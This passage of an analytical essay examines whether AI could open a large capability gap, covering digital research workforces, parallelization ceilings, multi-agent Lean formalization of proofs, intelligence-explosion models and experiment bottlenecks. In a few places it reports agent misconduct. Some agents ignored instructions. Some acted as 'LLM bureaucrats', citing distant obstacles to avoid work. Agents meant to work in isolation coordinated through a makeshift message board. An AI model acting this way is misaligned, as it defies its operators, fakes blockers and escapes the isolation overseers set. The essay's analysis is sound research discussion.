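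The weak point is the word "top", because half a million tokens is how much those models wrote, which may be very different from how much a model would have to write to do a top researcher's work. Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level systems will need about as much compute to run as today's. If such a system needed ten times the compute per token and ten times the tokens, the 20 million would shrink to 200,000, which would still be a huge research staff. The compute needed to do one researcher's work would have to rise about ten-thousandfold before the workforce fell to the few thousand researchers that frontier companies employ now. The conclusion that one developer could greatly outnumber its own human staff can therefore hold even if the inputs are very wrong. But it does require an expert-level system, and no amount of compute makes up for not having one.

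The figure also changes over time. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a fixed budget would pay for about 13 times as many digital workers each year at the same level of performance. In practice, developers spend much of the saving on larger models that run for longer on each task.

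### Why numbers do not turn directly into speed

Epoch AI guesses that frontier AI companies have around 10,000 employees in total. Seven million digital workers would be 700 times as many, but they would not make research go 700 times as fast, because people who work on the same problem at the same time often duplicate each other's work.

Economists express this duplication penalty with an exponent, usually written λ (lambda). If N is the number of equally good researchers and everything else stays the same, the speed of progress is proportional to N^λ. With λ = 1 there is no penalty, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress a hundred times as fast. With λ = 0.5 they make progress ten times as fast, because the square root of 100 is 10. The 700-fold workforce would then still speed research up about 26 times, fitting 26 years of work at the old pace into one.

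Nobody has a good measurement of λ for AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, taken from economists' work on research productivity, at which a hundredfold workforce yields about 32 times the progress. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three branches of AI research and get 1.40, at which the same workforce would yield more than 600 times the progress. An exponent above 1 would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way, which is hard to believe as a general law. The estimates come from years in which computing power was also growing quickly, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to that growth. The predicted effect of a hundredfold workforce is more than 60 times larger with a λ of 1.40 than with a λ of 0.5.

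A deeper fault in the formula is that, for any λ above zero, it implies that enough researchers can produce any speed of progress. The economist Philip Trammell examines this fault in his July 2026 paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. In a summary of the paper, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) asks the reader to imagine trying to double a robot factory's productivity. It will not double in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers work on it with today's tools. Somebody has to find, build and test the improvements, and several rounds of this have to happen in order.

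Trammell therefore caps the research effort that counts at any moment at the amount that existing tools and organization can divide up and put back together. He calls these tools and organization "parallelization technology". If they could make use of only 100,000 researchers, the other 6.9 million in Epoch AI's estimate would add nothing until somebody improved the technology.

The long-run outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the ordinary models are right and the ceiling never matters. If it rises more slowly than the effort but faster than the technology itself improves, progress still accelerates without limit, but later. If it rises even more slowly, automation may permanently raise the growth rate without causing runaway acceleration. Trammell doesn't say which of these is likely. He thinks automated research would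 probably still produce an explosion of technology, but that forecasts of its timing leave out a number that almost no one has tried to measure.

Two things limit how much adding researchers can speed up AI research. The first is that some experimental steps can't start until earlier ones finish. If a project takes 100 days and ten of them go to such steps, even an unlimited number of helpers can't finish it in less than ten days. Faster thinking doesn't shorten those ten days either, though faster chips might. The second is coordination, because a million researchers are useful only if they make different plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Trammell expects digital researchers to coordinate much better than people, since a new copy needs no years of education and can read all the shared records at once. He describes this as a large one-time increase in the limit,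 after which further research still has to raise it.

Trammell argues that there is a ceiling but offers no data on where it lies. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem and the same amount of time, to find the size at which extra agents stop helping. This experiment would be fairly cheap to run and more useful than further estimates from historical data.

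Even perfectly coordinated copies of a model might lack the kind of ability a task requires. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the usual models of an intelligence explosion assume enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies, implausibly in his view, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If he is right, an estimate of how many workers a model's copies could replace on tasks it does well doesn't apply to tasks it can't do, however many copies there are.

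### Large groups of agents at work

In 2026, two very large projects showed how groups of AI agents cooperate in practice. Both formalized mathematical proofs, rewriting them in a programming language called Lean so that a computer could check every step. This work is long and tedious because proofs written for people leave out steps that seem obvious, and Lean requires every step.

Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, a project at Meta, formalized a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages in one week. They used about 30,000 agents, each with a limited task and all running on the same model, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. Some agents translated statements into Lean, others proved them, and others looked for problems in the shared code. About 45 percent of the agents only reviewed other agents' work. The project formalized all 340 target theorems and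 definitions for about $100,000, which Gloeckle and colleagues think is close to what human experts would have cost, and perhaps less.

The project succeeded despite considerable confusion. Agents in three different chapters each defined the same mathematical object, and an attempt to replace the three definitions with a shared one temporarily added a fourth. Other agents ignored their instructions and spent time on hard theorems that the book mentions only in passing. All finished work had to go through a single queue, and the shared code sometimes changed so much while a contribution waited that the contribution no longer fitted. Agents whose work was repeatedly rejected gave up and filed a report of the problem. The system then launched more agents to deal with the reports, which made the queue longer.

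Rules helped less than one might expect. When the researchers required agents to document whatever was holding them up, some became what the paper calls "LLM bureaucrats", explaining why a distant problem prevented them from working. Under looser rules, agents took more initiative but also duplicated more code. In the end, people stopped the run a few times and had separate agents write a thorough report on the whole project before resuming it. Large organizations have most of the same problems. Copying removes the need to train new staff, but somebody still has to decide who does what.

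The second project was the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents produced a complete computer-checked version in 11 days in August 2026. It has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally set priorities but wrote none of the mathematics. At the conversion rate that Chan and colleagues use, the six billion tokens the agents wrote would equal about 12,000 researcher-days, or some fifty working years.

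The first attempts had failed. Agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a Columbia University project page, they also lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated each other's work. The paper *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this tends to happen when many agents edit the same files, because each agent's changes affect what the others are doing, and a change in one place can force the computer to recheck everything that depends on it.

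Anthropic succeeded after moving the work to Prove2Me, the platform that Chen and colleagues built. Prove2Me separates a theorem's statement from its proof. Once an agent posts a statement, nobody can change it, so other agents can safely use it in their own proofs before anyone has proved it. A shared map records how the statements depend on each other and which are still open. An agent can therefore pick an open statement and work on it without knowing much about the rest of the project.

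This is parallelization technology in Trammell's sense, and a good sign that the ceiling can move quickly. But Anthropic doesn't report running the same agents with and without the platform under equal conditions, so we can't isolate the platform's effect. One of the platform's designers also works at Anthropic and started the Fermat project.

Even the successful run contained a lot of duplication. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes Claude's own assessment that about 40 percent of the theorem statements in the finished proof's files are exact repeats of statements in other files. Agents declared one basic lemma more than 300 times. Because the agents worked in isolation, they rarely got in each other's way but kept rebuilding things that already existed. This was probably a worthwhile tradeoff for a project with plenty of tokens.

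Formalization also suits large groups unusually well. Mathematicians had already found the proof, so the agents had a route to follow, and they could use Lean to check each piece within minutes or hours. A group trying to invent a drug or a new kind of chip has to guess which pieces are worth making, and may wait months to learn that one of them was wrong. The two projects show that thousands of copies can share a large, well-specified job, but they are much weaker evidence that copies could do the same on an open problem. Agents can also sometimes cooperate without a platform built for it. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board.

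### Whether copies share their errors

A hundred copies of an expert have the same knowledge, and presumably many of the same blind spots. Trammell calls this a severe limitation of today's systems. Even if the copies were all as intelligent as Einstein, they would have much the same biases. He suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced more slowly with a hundred Einsteins working on it than with one Einstein and one Bohr.

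A standard result in statistics shows how much correlated errors can limit the benefit of adding copies. Suppose n equally reliable advisers each make an estimate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (rho), where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average from n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent advisers. A million copies are therefore equivalent to about ten independent advisers if ρ is 0.1, and to about two if ρ is 0.5. The formula applies to pooled judgment, such as a forecast or a choice of strategy. It matters less where one success is enough and a checker can recognize it, because a million slightly different attempts are then better than ten.

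The Fermat agents caught one another's mistakes. They usually checked a statement before any of them tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. On the last evening, an agent objected to a lemma that another had already approved. The second agent rechecked its reasoning, found an elementary error, and decided to post a correction. So copies of one model don't always make the same mistakes, at least when they approach a question in different ways. However, Anthropic and Claude chose these examples, and they would not include a mistake that every copy made, because no copy would have noticed it.

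In Meta's project, agents working on different parts of the book wrote two definitions of the same complicated procedure, and both were wrong in different ways. Reviewers running on the same model accepted both. Other agents proved theorems when the wrong definitions allowed it, and when a definition made a theorem false, they recorded counterexamples without tracing the problem to the definition. Lean could not catch these errors because it checks only whether a proof establishes a statement, not whether the statement means what the mathematician intended.

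Chen and colleagues try to make the checkers more independent. On Prove2Me, an agent that has never seen the original mathematics reads the Lean code and translates it back into ordinary notation, and a person compares the result with the source. Developers could also train copies to differ from one another. Trammell expects that AI teams will eventually be more varied than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to change than brains.

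Until then, opponents can exploit the copies' sameness, because a misleading message that fools one copy has a good chance of fooling the rest. Human organizations are slower and argue more, but their members are seldom all wrong for the same reason.

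## AI research done by AI: how a large gap could open

The third premise is that the gap between AI systems and people could open quickly. The usual reason for thinking so is that AI systems could do AI research themselves. A developer would use its current systems to build better ones, and each new generation would do more of the research than the last, and do it better. An intelligence explosion is a steep acceleration of this kind, in which years of advances take months or less.

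A machine that can design better machines than people can would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, though I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow. Progress could accelerate or die out, depending on how much each round of AI research adds and how long it takes. Similarly, sound looping between a microphone and a loudspeaker builds to a shriek if it comes back louder each time and fades if it comes back quieter.

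Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, because a developer can use an improved model for research almost at once, while better chips usually have to wait years for new factories. Software progress can reduce the computing power a model needs or let it do things no earlier model could. Either kind of progress can speed up further research. For example, if a new method halves the computing power that an artificial researcher needs, the same data center can run twice as many researchers, all of which can look for the next method.

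Older technologies have feedback loops too. Engineers use computers to design computer chips, for example. But people have still done most of the work, so a faster chip has sped up only a small part of designing the next one. As AI systems take over more of AI research, each advance speeds up more of the process.

### When growth fades, compounds or accelerates

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts with the simplest equation for such a loop. Let A be some measure of how capable AI systems are. Then

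dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The constant k scales that speed, and r determines how strongly it depends on the current level of A.

If r is exactly 1, doubling A doubles the speed at which it grows, so A grows by the same percentage every year, like money at compound interest. If r is below 1, A may keep rising, but its percentage growth rate falls. If r is above 1, that rate rises. With r = 2 and the simplest starting values, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), where t is the time in years. A reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and it approaches infinity as t approaches 1. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line at t = 1, called a vertical asymptote or a singularity. Ord is not sure that anybody in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. The equation would have to stop fitting before then, but it might hold through a very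 large increase in A first.

To work out what r might be, Ord uses a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers, δ is how productive each one is, and λ is the duplication penalty from the previous section. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a research staff of fixed size improves A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same staff adds the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. For any β above 0, percentage growth slows toward zero unless the staff keeps growing.

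Full automation would do the hiring. Suppose AI systems do all the research and A measures how efficiently they run. The number of artificial researchers is then the available compute, C, multiplied by A. Replacing L with CA gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent is now 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Growth therefore accelerates if the benefit of a bigger research staff outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Ord points out that this models an explosion in the amount of AI labor. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

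Chan and colleagues use r for a different quantity, λ/β, which they call the "returns to research effort". It is roughly the number of times A doubles when total research effort doubles once. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, but they usually differ elsewhere.

| λ | β | Ord's exponent, 1 + λ − β | Returns to research effort, λ/β | Percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Fades |
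| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | Stays constant |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | Accelerates |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 | Accelerates |

The last row contains the averages that Chan and colleagues use. The two quantities agree there only because β is almost exactly 1.

### The time each round takes

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI development happens in steps. Each system has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and he shows that it determines whether a vertical asymptote is possible.

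Suppose no round can take less than a month. Then at most twelve rounds fit into a year, and since each adds a finite amount, A is still finite at the end of the year, however large the gains are. A can reach infinity in a finite time only if the loop completes infinitely many rounds in that time, so the time per round has to shrink quickly toward zero.

In a 1985 example by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, artificial researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so the number of doublings within four years is infinite. If the rounds instead took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total would grow without limit, and computer speed would stay finite at every date, even if the gain per round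 became astronomically large. On Solomonoff's schedule, adding the same small amount of speed in every round would be enough to make it infinite within four years.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and the gains would probably run out quickly. Designing a better training process takes months. Chan and colleagues note that a single training run for a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this wait by improving a model they have already trained, though nobody knows how much improvement this allows.

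A minimum generation time keeps A from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth could still be very fast. Four rounds a year, each bringing a tenfold improvement, would multiply A by ten thousand. Ord expects an explosion, if one happens, to go through several phases. Growth is steady at first, at the pace of human research, then speeds up as AI systems take over and the rounds get shorter. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles at a much higher steady rate, and finally it levels off near some ceiling. The ceiling could be well below the best possible mind, because chips, training methods or data might reach their limits first.

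The strategic advantage depends on how much AI research speeds up and how long the fast phase lasts. Ord points out that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of progress every year. A company three months behind the leader would then be two and a half years behind, measured at the old pace.

### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), is the best-known evidence on β. They compared research effort with results in fields such as computer chips, farming and medicine, and found that the same progress kept requiring more researchers. By their count, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

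Sceptics about an intelligence explosion often cite these results, which are good evidence that β is above zero but don't show that it is larger than λ. Over those four decades, chip density doubled about twenty times, while research effort doubled only about four times. That is a return of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If chips had supplied their own researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply. The comparison is loose because Bloom and colleagues count spending on equipment as well as on people, and Chan and colleagues note that returns are lower when only labor grows. Chips are also an unusually favorable case, and returns in the wider economy were far lower.

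Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, made similar estimates for three branches of AI research. Their central values for the returns to research effort range from 1.2 to 1.9, and values above 1 mean that progress accelerates. But Chan and colleagues give 90 percent intervals of about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last, for language models, is entirely above 1. A table in Tadepalli's paper also includes a published estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, which would mean that progress fades.

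These figures have errors in both directions. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who published papers, a crude measure of the work inside private companies. The growth in computing power that makes λ hard to estimate probably inflates the estimated returns as well. In the other direction, most such estimates leave out gains that developers make after the main training run, which have become an important source of progress.

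Chan and colleagues use the averages from these estimates to work out how fast an explosion might go. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 31 percent, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. They assume the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software progress. The second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the first nine together about 17. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

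The 17 months are counted from the point when AI systems can do all of AI research, not from today. The calculation also assumes that returns stay at the same level throughout, that compute and data don't run short, and that an increase in A produces a proportional increase in the effective number of researchers.

The result also depends on a value of λ above 1, which is doubtful. If λ is 0.75 instead, and β is lowered to keep the returns the same, reaching ten times the pace would take about sixteen doublings and two and a half years, which is still very fast. But if λ is 0.75 and β stays at 1.01, progress fades and never speeds up. We can estimate the ratio of the two numbers from historical growth rates much better than we can estimate either number alone, so the first change is more reasonable. Even so, the result is so sensitive to these values that it shouldn't count for much as a prediction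 of dates.

### Experiments and tasks that only people can do

AI systems doing research would need computers for their experiments as well as for their own thinking. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily research labor can replace experimental compute. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. When it is close to zero, more of one input is almost useless without more of the other, like extra bakers in a bakery with one oven.

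Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from two versions of their model. In the basic version, labor and compute substitute easily for each other, so adding many artificial researchers could speed up progress even with a fixed number of chips. The second version accounts for the possibility that experiments may have to grow as the leading models grow. In that version, the elasticity of substitution is about zero, so more researchers would achieve little without more compute. Both results are uncertain because Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and research compute.

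It isn't clear which version is closer to the truth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and to training that did not directly produce a released model, so compute is evidently valuable for experiments. More efficient methods alone don't solve the problem of limited compute, since they reduce the compute needed for an experiment and for the final training run in the same proportion. However, researchers already predict the behavior of large models from much smaller ones, and a huge staff of artificial researchers might become very good at it.

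A related finding counts against an explosion based on software alone. Gundlach and colleagues rebuilt older AI systems with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli's summary, a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, leaving only about a 2.6-fold gain that was the same at every scale. If this is typical, new methods might improve efficiency much less once the supply of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. With fixed computing power, they might have looked for different methods and found them.

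Tasks that only people can do could also hold up the loop. If AI systems did 90 percent of the work instantly and people had to do the rest, the people could move to the remaining tenth, and research would go up to ten times as fast. It couldn't go any faster, however many artificial researchers there were. Tadepalli gives a general formula for this limit:

maximum research capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

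Here L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how far more work on one task can make up for less work on another. The limit depends on σ as well as α. Automating 90 percent of tasks gives the tenfold limit if σ is 0, but a limit of about 370-fold if σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's main assumption.

Tadepalli concludes that an explosion needs two kinds of progress at once. AI systems have to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that those tasks don't slow everything else down. The computing power they need for each task also has to fall quickly enough, because a fixed supply of chips is spread over more and more tasks. The returns to each kind of progress have to be above 1. His main estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for reducing computing needs, so the second is only just above the threshold.

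When Tadepalli varied his inputs across the range of published evidence, both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the simulations. He warns that this is not a 49 percent chance of an explosion. His model leaves out experimental compute, perhaps the most important bottleneck, and the possibility that AI systems become much better than people at choosing research directions. The more useful result is that the return on running costs was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. How fast models get cheaper at a fixed level of ability may be a better guide to whether the loop can sustain itself than what new models can do, which is the focus of most public discussion.

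### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. The claim requires growth to accelerate for a long time, and Thorstad thinks such an unusual prediction needs unusually good evidence. He doubts it because ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, circuits can't keep shrinking forever, and large increases in computing power have often brought only modest increases in performance. In chess and weather forecasting, for instance, results improved roughly linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

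Thorstad also thinks that the two leading defenses of the idea fall short. David Chalmers argued in 2010 that an increase in intelligence should bring at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He suggested that a fairly small difference in ability let Alan Turing invent the computer, while an average person invents nothing important. Thorstad replies that a comparison within the human range reveals little about whether the proportion would hold for generation after generation of machines. Bostrom describes the speed of improvement as the effort applied to a system divided by its resistance to improvement. Thorstad objects that Bostrom gives reasons why the resistance might be low at certain moments, but not why it would stay low.

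These are sound objections to Good's "unquestionably", but they are less effective against the more modest claim that an explosion is possible. The equations already include diminishing returns, as β, and acceleration requires only that β be smaller than λ. Thorstad could fairly answer that a few noisy estimates are not the unusually good evidence he asked for.

A more basic problem with the argument from chess is that its conclusion depends on how progress is measured. Ord explains that a chess rating is a logarithm of playing strength. On the usual scale, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. The progress of chess programs is therefore linear in ratings but exponential in odds, and there is no agreed way to decide which measures intelligence. This weakens Thorstad's argument and, equally, any argument for an intelligence explosion that relies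 on the shape of a benchmark curve.

Physical limits matter only if they are close, because the third premise doesn't require prolonged growth. Ten years of progress in one year, followed by a plateau, would still open a large gap. Thorstad's point about slow steps holds up best, because nobody has yet shown that AI research can go much faster without larger experiments, or without the people who still do part of the work.

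### How far the loop has come

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the most widely used measure of what AI agents can do by themselves. This measure, the time horizon, is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model can complete it half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. According to the METR figures that Tadepalli uses, the time horizon of the leading models doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or every 131 days counting only from 2023. Chan and colleagues extend a still faster recent trend and project that by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to complete research projects of several months.

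That forecast goes well beyond what METR can currently measure. Its longest tasks are about 16 hours, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in the spring of 2026. Ord adds that even an infinite time horizon would only mean that a system never failed at this kind of task. It might still be bad at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

To measure automation inside the company, Anthropic divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had taken over each one. Chan and colleagues report that the share of this work its systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026, though Anthropic used its own models to do the rating.

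The 26 percent share is different from the resulting speedup in research. If we treat the share as α in Tadepalli's formula, even unlimited artificial labor would raise research capacity by only 35 percent with σ at 0, and would slightly more than double it with σ at 0.61. The true limit may be higher, because AI also helps people with the other 74 percent. But the formula explains how a company can automate a quarter of its research without any explosion, and why automating the last quarter would matter much more than automating the first.

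Self-reported gains are larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers put their productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and an Anthropic survey in which staff put theirs at about four times. A 2025 METR experiment gives good reason to discount such answers. Experienced programmers took longer when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster.

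Cunningham and colleagues examine whether gains of this size are enough for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They put the returns to research at about 1 and estimate from past models how much better methods raise the index. On these assumptions, progress keeps accelerating if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive to meet this threshold.

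The actual gains seem to have been smaller. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Even if Anthropic's staff did become four times as productive over that period, the gain is only about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

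This conclusion is reasonable, but the margin is smaller than it looks. The 15 percent threshold depends on returns of about 1. With Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.9 for language models, it would drop to about 8 percent, just below the estimated gain. But that estimate is probably too high, because staff tend to overrate their own speed-up and their work is only one input to research. Ord warns more generally that a measurement over a limited period can't show whether an explosion has begun, because the returns may rise or fall later.

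They could fall because the easy improvements run out. If the code that runs a model's calculations already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress may come in temporary spurts. They also think progress is more likely to accelerate first in narrow abilities, such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer quickly. A lead in those fields would not automatically become a lead in biology or engineering, unless the faster research also produced systems that could learn new subjects from very little data.

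## Gaining knowledge: reasoning, data and experiment

The fourth premise is that greater intelligence would speed up discovery, even in fields such as biology where discovery depends on data and slow experiments. These limits would least constrain a system that could learn new subjects from very little data. How much it could achieve depends on how much can be worked out by reasoning from existing data.

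### How far thought can go

"That Alien Message", a 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the boldest case that reasoning can make up for scarce data. People on an Earth full of geniuses find a message in the night sky, sent by beings in a universe with different laws of physics. The senders live so slowly that people have a long time to study each small piece before the next arrives. They work out the senders' physics and eventually take control of their world. The people stand for a superintelligent AI, and the senders stand for humanity. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

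Considering a theory is much less than knowing that it is true, and Yudkowsky accepts that Newton's theory might still look more likely at that point. For an apple near the ground, the two theories differ by less than one part in a billion, which is far too little to see in a webcam picture about a thousand pixels high. Three frames would fit both theories equally well, along with endless others, including one in which gravity stops next year. More thought wouldn't help, because the frames contain no evidence that favors one theory over the other. Somebody has to measure a quantity for which the theories' predictions differ by more than the instrument's error.

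The history of general relativity partly supports Yudkowsky. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier showed that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Nobody could explain this until Einstein did in 1915. Astronomers already had the crucial measurement, so a much better thinker might have found the explanation decades earlier. But Le Verrier needed about 150 years of observations to find the discrepancy.

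Published research may contain many findings that nobody has yet connected. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers described how fish oil affects the blood, while another described related blood problems in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. The two groups rarely cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help, and a small clinical trial later found that it did for some patients. An AI system that had read all the published research could probably make many such connections, but each would still need a trial.

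### Counting the experiments

A small example shows how many experiments a perfect reasoner could save. Suppose that exactly one of N hypotheses is true, that all are equally likely, and that each experiment answers one yes-or-no question. After k experiments there are 2^k possible sequences of answers, and each sequence can single out only one hypothesis. To be sure of finding the true one, the reasoner therefore needs 2^k to be at least N, or

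k ≥ log₂ N

A reasoner who starts with 1,000 hypotheses and chooses experiments that each rule out half of those remaining can find the right one in ten experiments. The first experiment leaves 500 hypotheses, the second leaves 250, and so on. A researcher who tested the hypotheses one at a time would need about 500 experiments on average. At one experiment a week, that is almost ten years instead of ten weeks.

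| Hypotheses | One at a time, on average | Perfect reasoner | Perfect reasoner when one answer in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 10 | At least 19 |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 20 | At least 38 |
| 1 billion | 500 million | 30 | At least 57 |

The last column is higher because an answer that is wrong one time in ten carries about 53 percent as much information as a reliable one.

Intelligence can therefore make nearly all the experiments unnecessary, though ten would still be needed. The reduction seems to me more important than the minimum. But human scientists don't test hypotheses at random either, so the real gain from superintelligence would be the difference between a good human scientist and a perfect one, which nobody has measured.

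The ten experiments can take one week instead of ten. If the reasoner numbers the hypotheses in binary, each experiment can determine one digit of the correct hypothesis's number, and ten laboratories can run all ten at once. The time discovery takes then depends on how many rounds of experiments must run in sequence and how long each round lasts.

Real research can be easier than the example. A DNA sequencer returns billions of letters rather than one yes or no, and a good theory can rule out most hypotheses before any experiment. Research can also be harder, because there may be no experiment that splits the possibilities in half, as when a chemist can only try one compound at a time. The true hypothesis may also be missing from the list, and then someone has to think of it. The formula leaves out the role of intelligence in thinking of new hypotheses, although this may be where a superintelligence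 would help most.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed these limits more generally in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask how much more a farm produces with one more worker but no more land. Amodei proposed asking the same about intelligence. The marginal returns to intelligence are the extra results people or machines achieve when intelligence rises and everything else stays the same.

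He named five factors that can keep these returns low. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow no faster when a genius studies them. Second, data may be scarce. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Third, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Fourth, laws and the need for consent restrict what researchers may do, especially to other people. Finally, nothing can get around the laws of physics.

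Amodei expects most of these limits to matter less over time, because an intelligent system would look for ways around them, such as replacing animal experiments with better experiments on cells. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, partly because he thinks a few discoveries drive much of the progress and many of them could have been made sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defense against viruses, for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a tool for editing genes.

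The figure is an executive's judgment, not based on measurement, and his company sells AI. It is still useful because it shows that even an optimist who takes experiments seriously expects about a tenfold speedup. That would be an enormous advantage over rivals without such systems, but much less than the story of the alien message suggests.

### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

Most of Amodei's limits don't apply to mathematics. A proof doesn't require growing cells or running a particle accelerator, and a computer can check it if somebody writes it in a language such as Lean. If intelligence has high returns in any field, it should have them in mathematics.

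The best test so far is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on a single vertical line. Before 2026, mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 percent of them. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2 percent.

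Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. On a second attempt it coordinated about 60 agents for a day and a half. Two developed the main ideas, 13 contributed to them, and 30 tried and failed to find new ones. The rest checked the arguments or helped write the paper. Sumner mostly sent messages of encouragement. The work took 31 million tokens, or about 62 researcher-days at the conversion rate that Chan and colleagues use.

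Like Swanson, Claude combined published results, in this case from recent papers by four mathematicians and a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Its many failures used only computing time. Testing the 650 ideas in a single laboratory, at a week each, would have taken twelve and a half years.

Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. But on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, one of the company's mathematicians, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper to explain it.

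### What the Lean community certified

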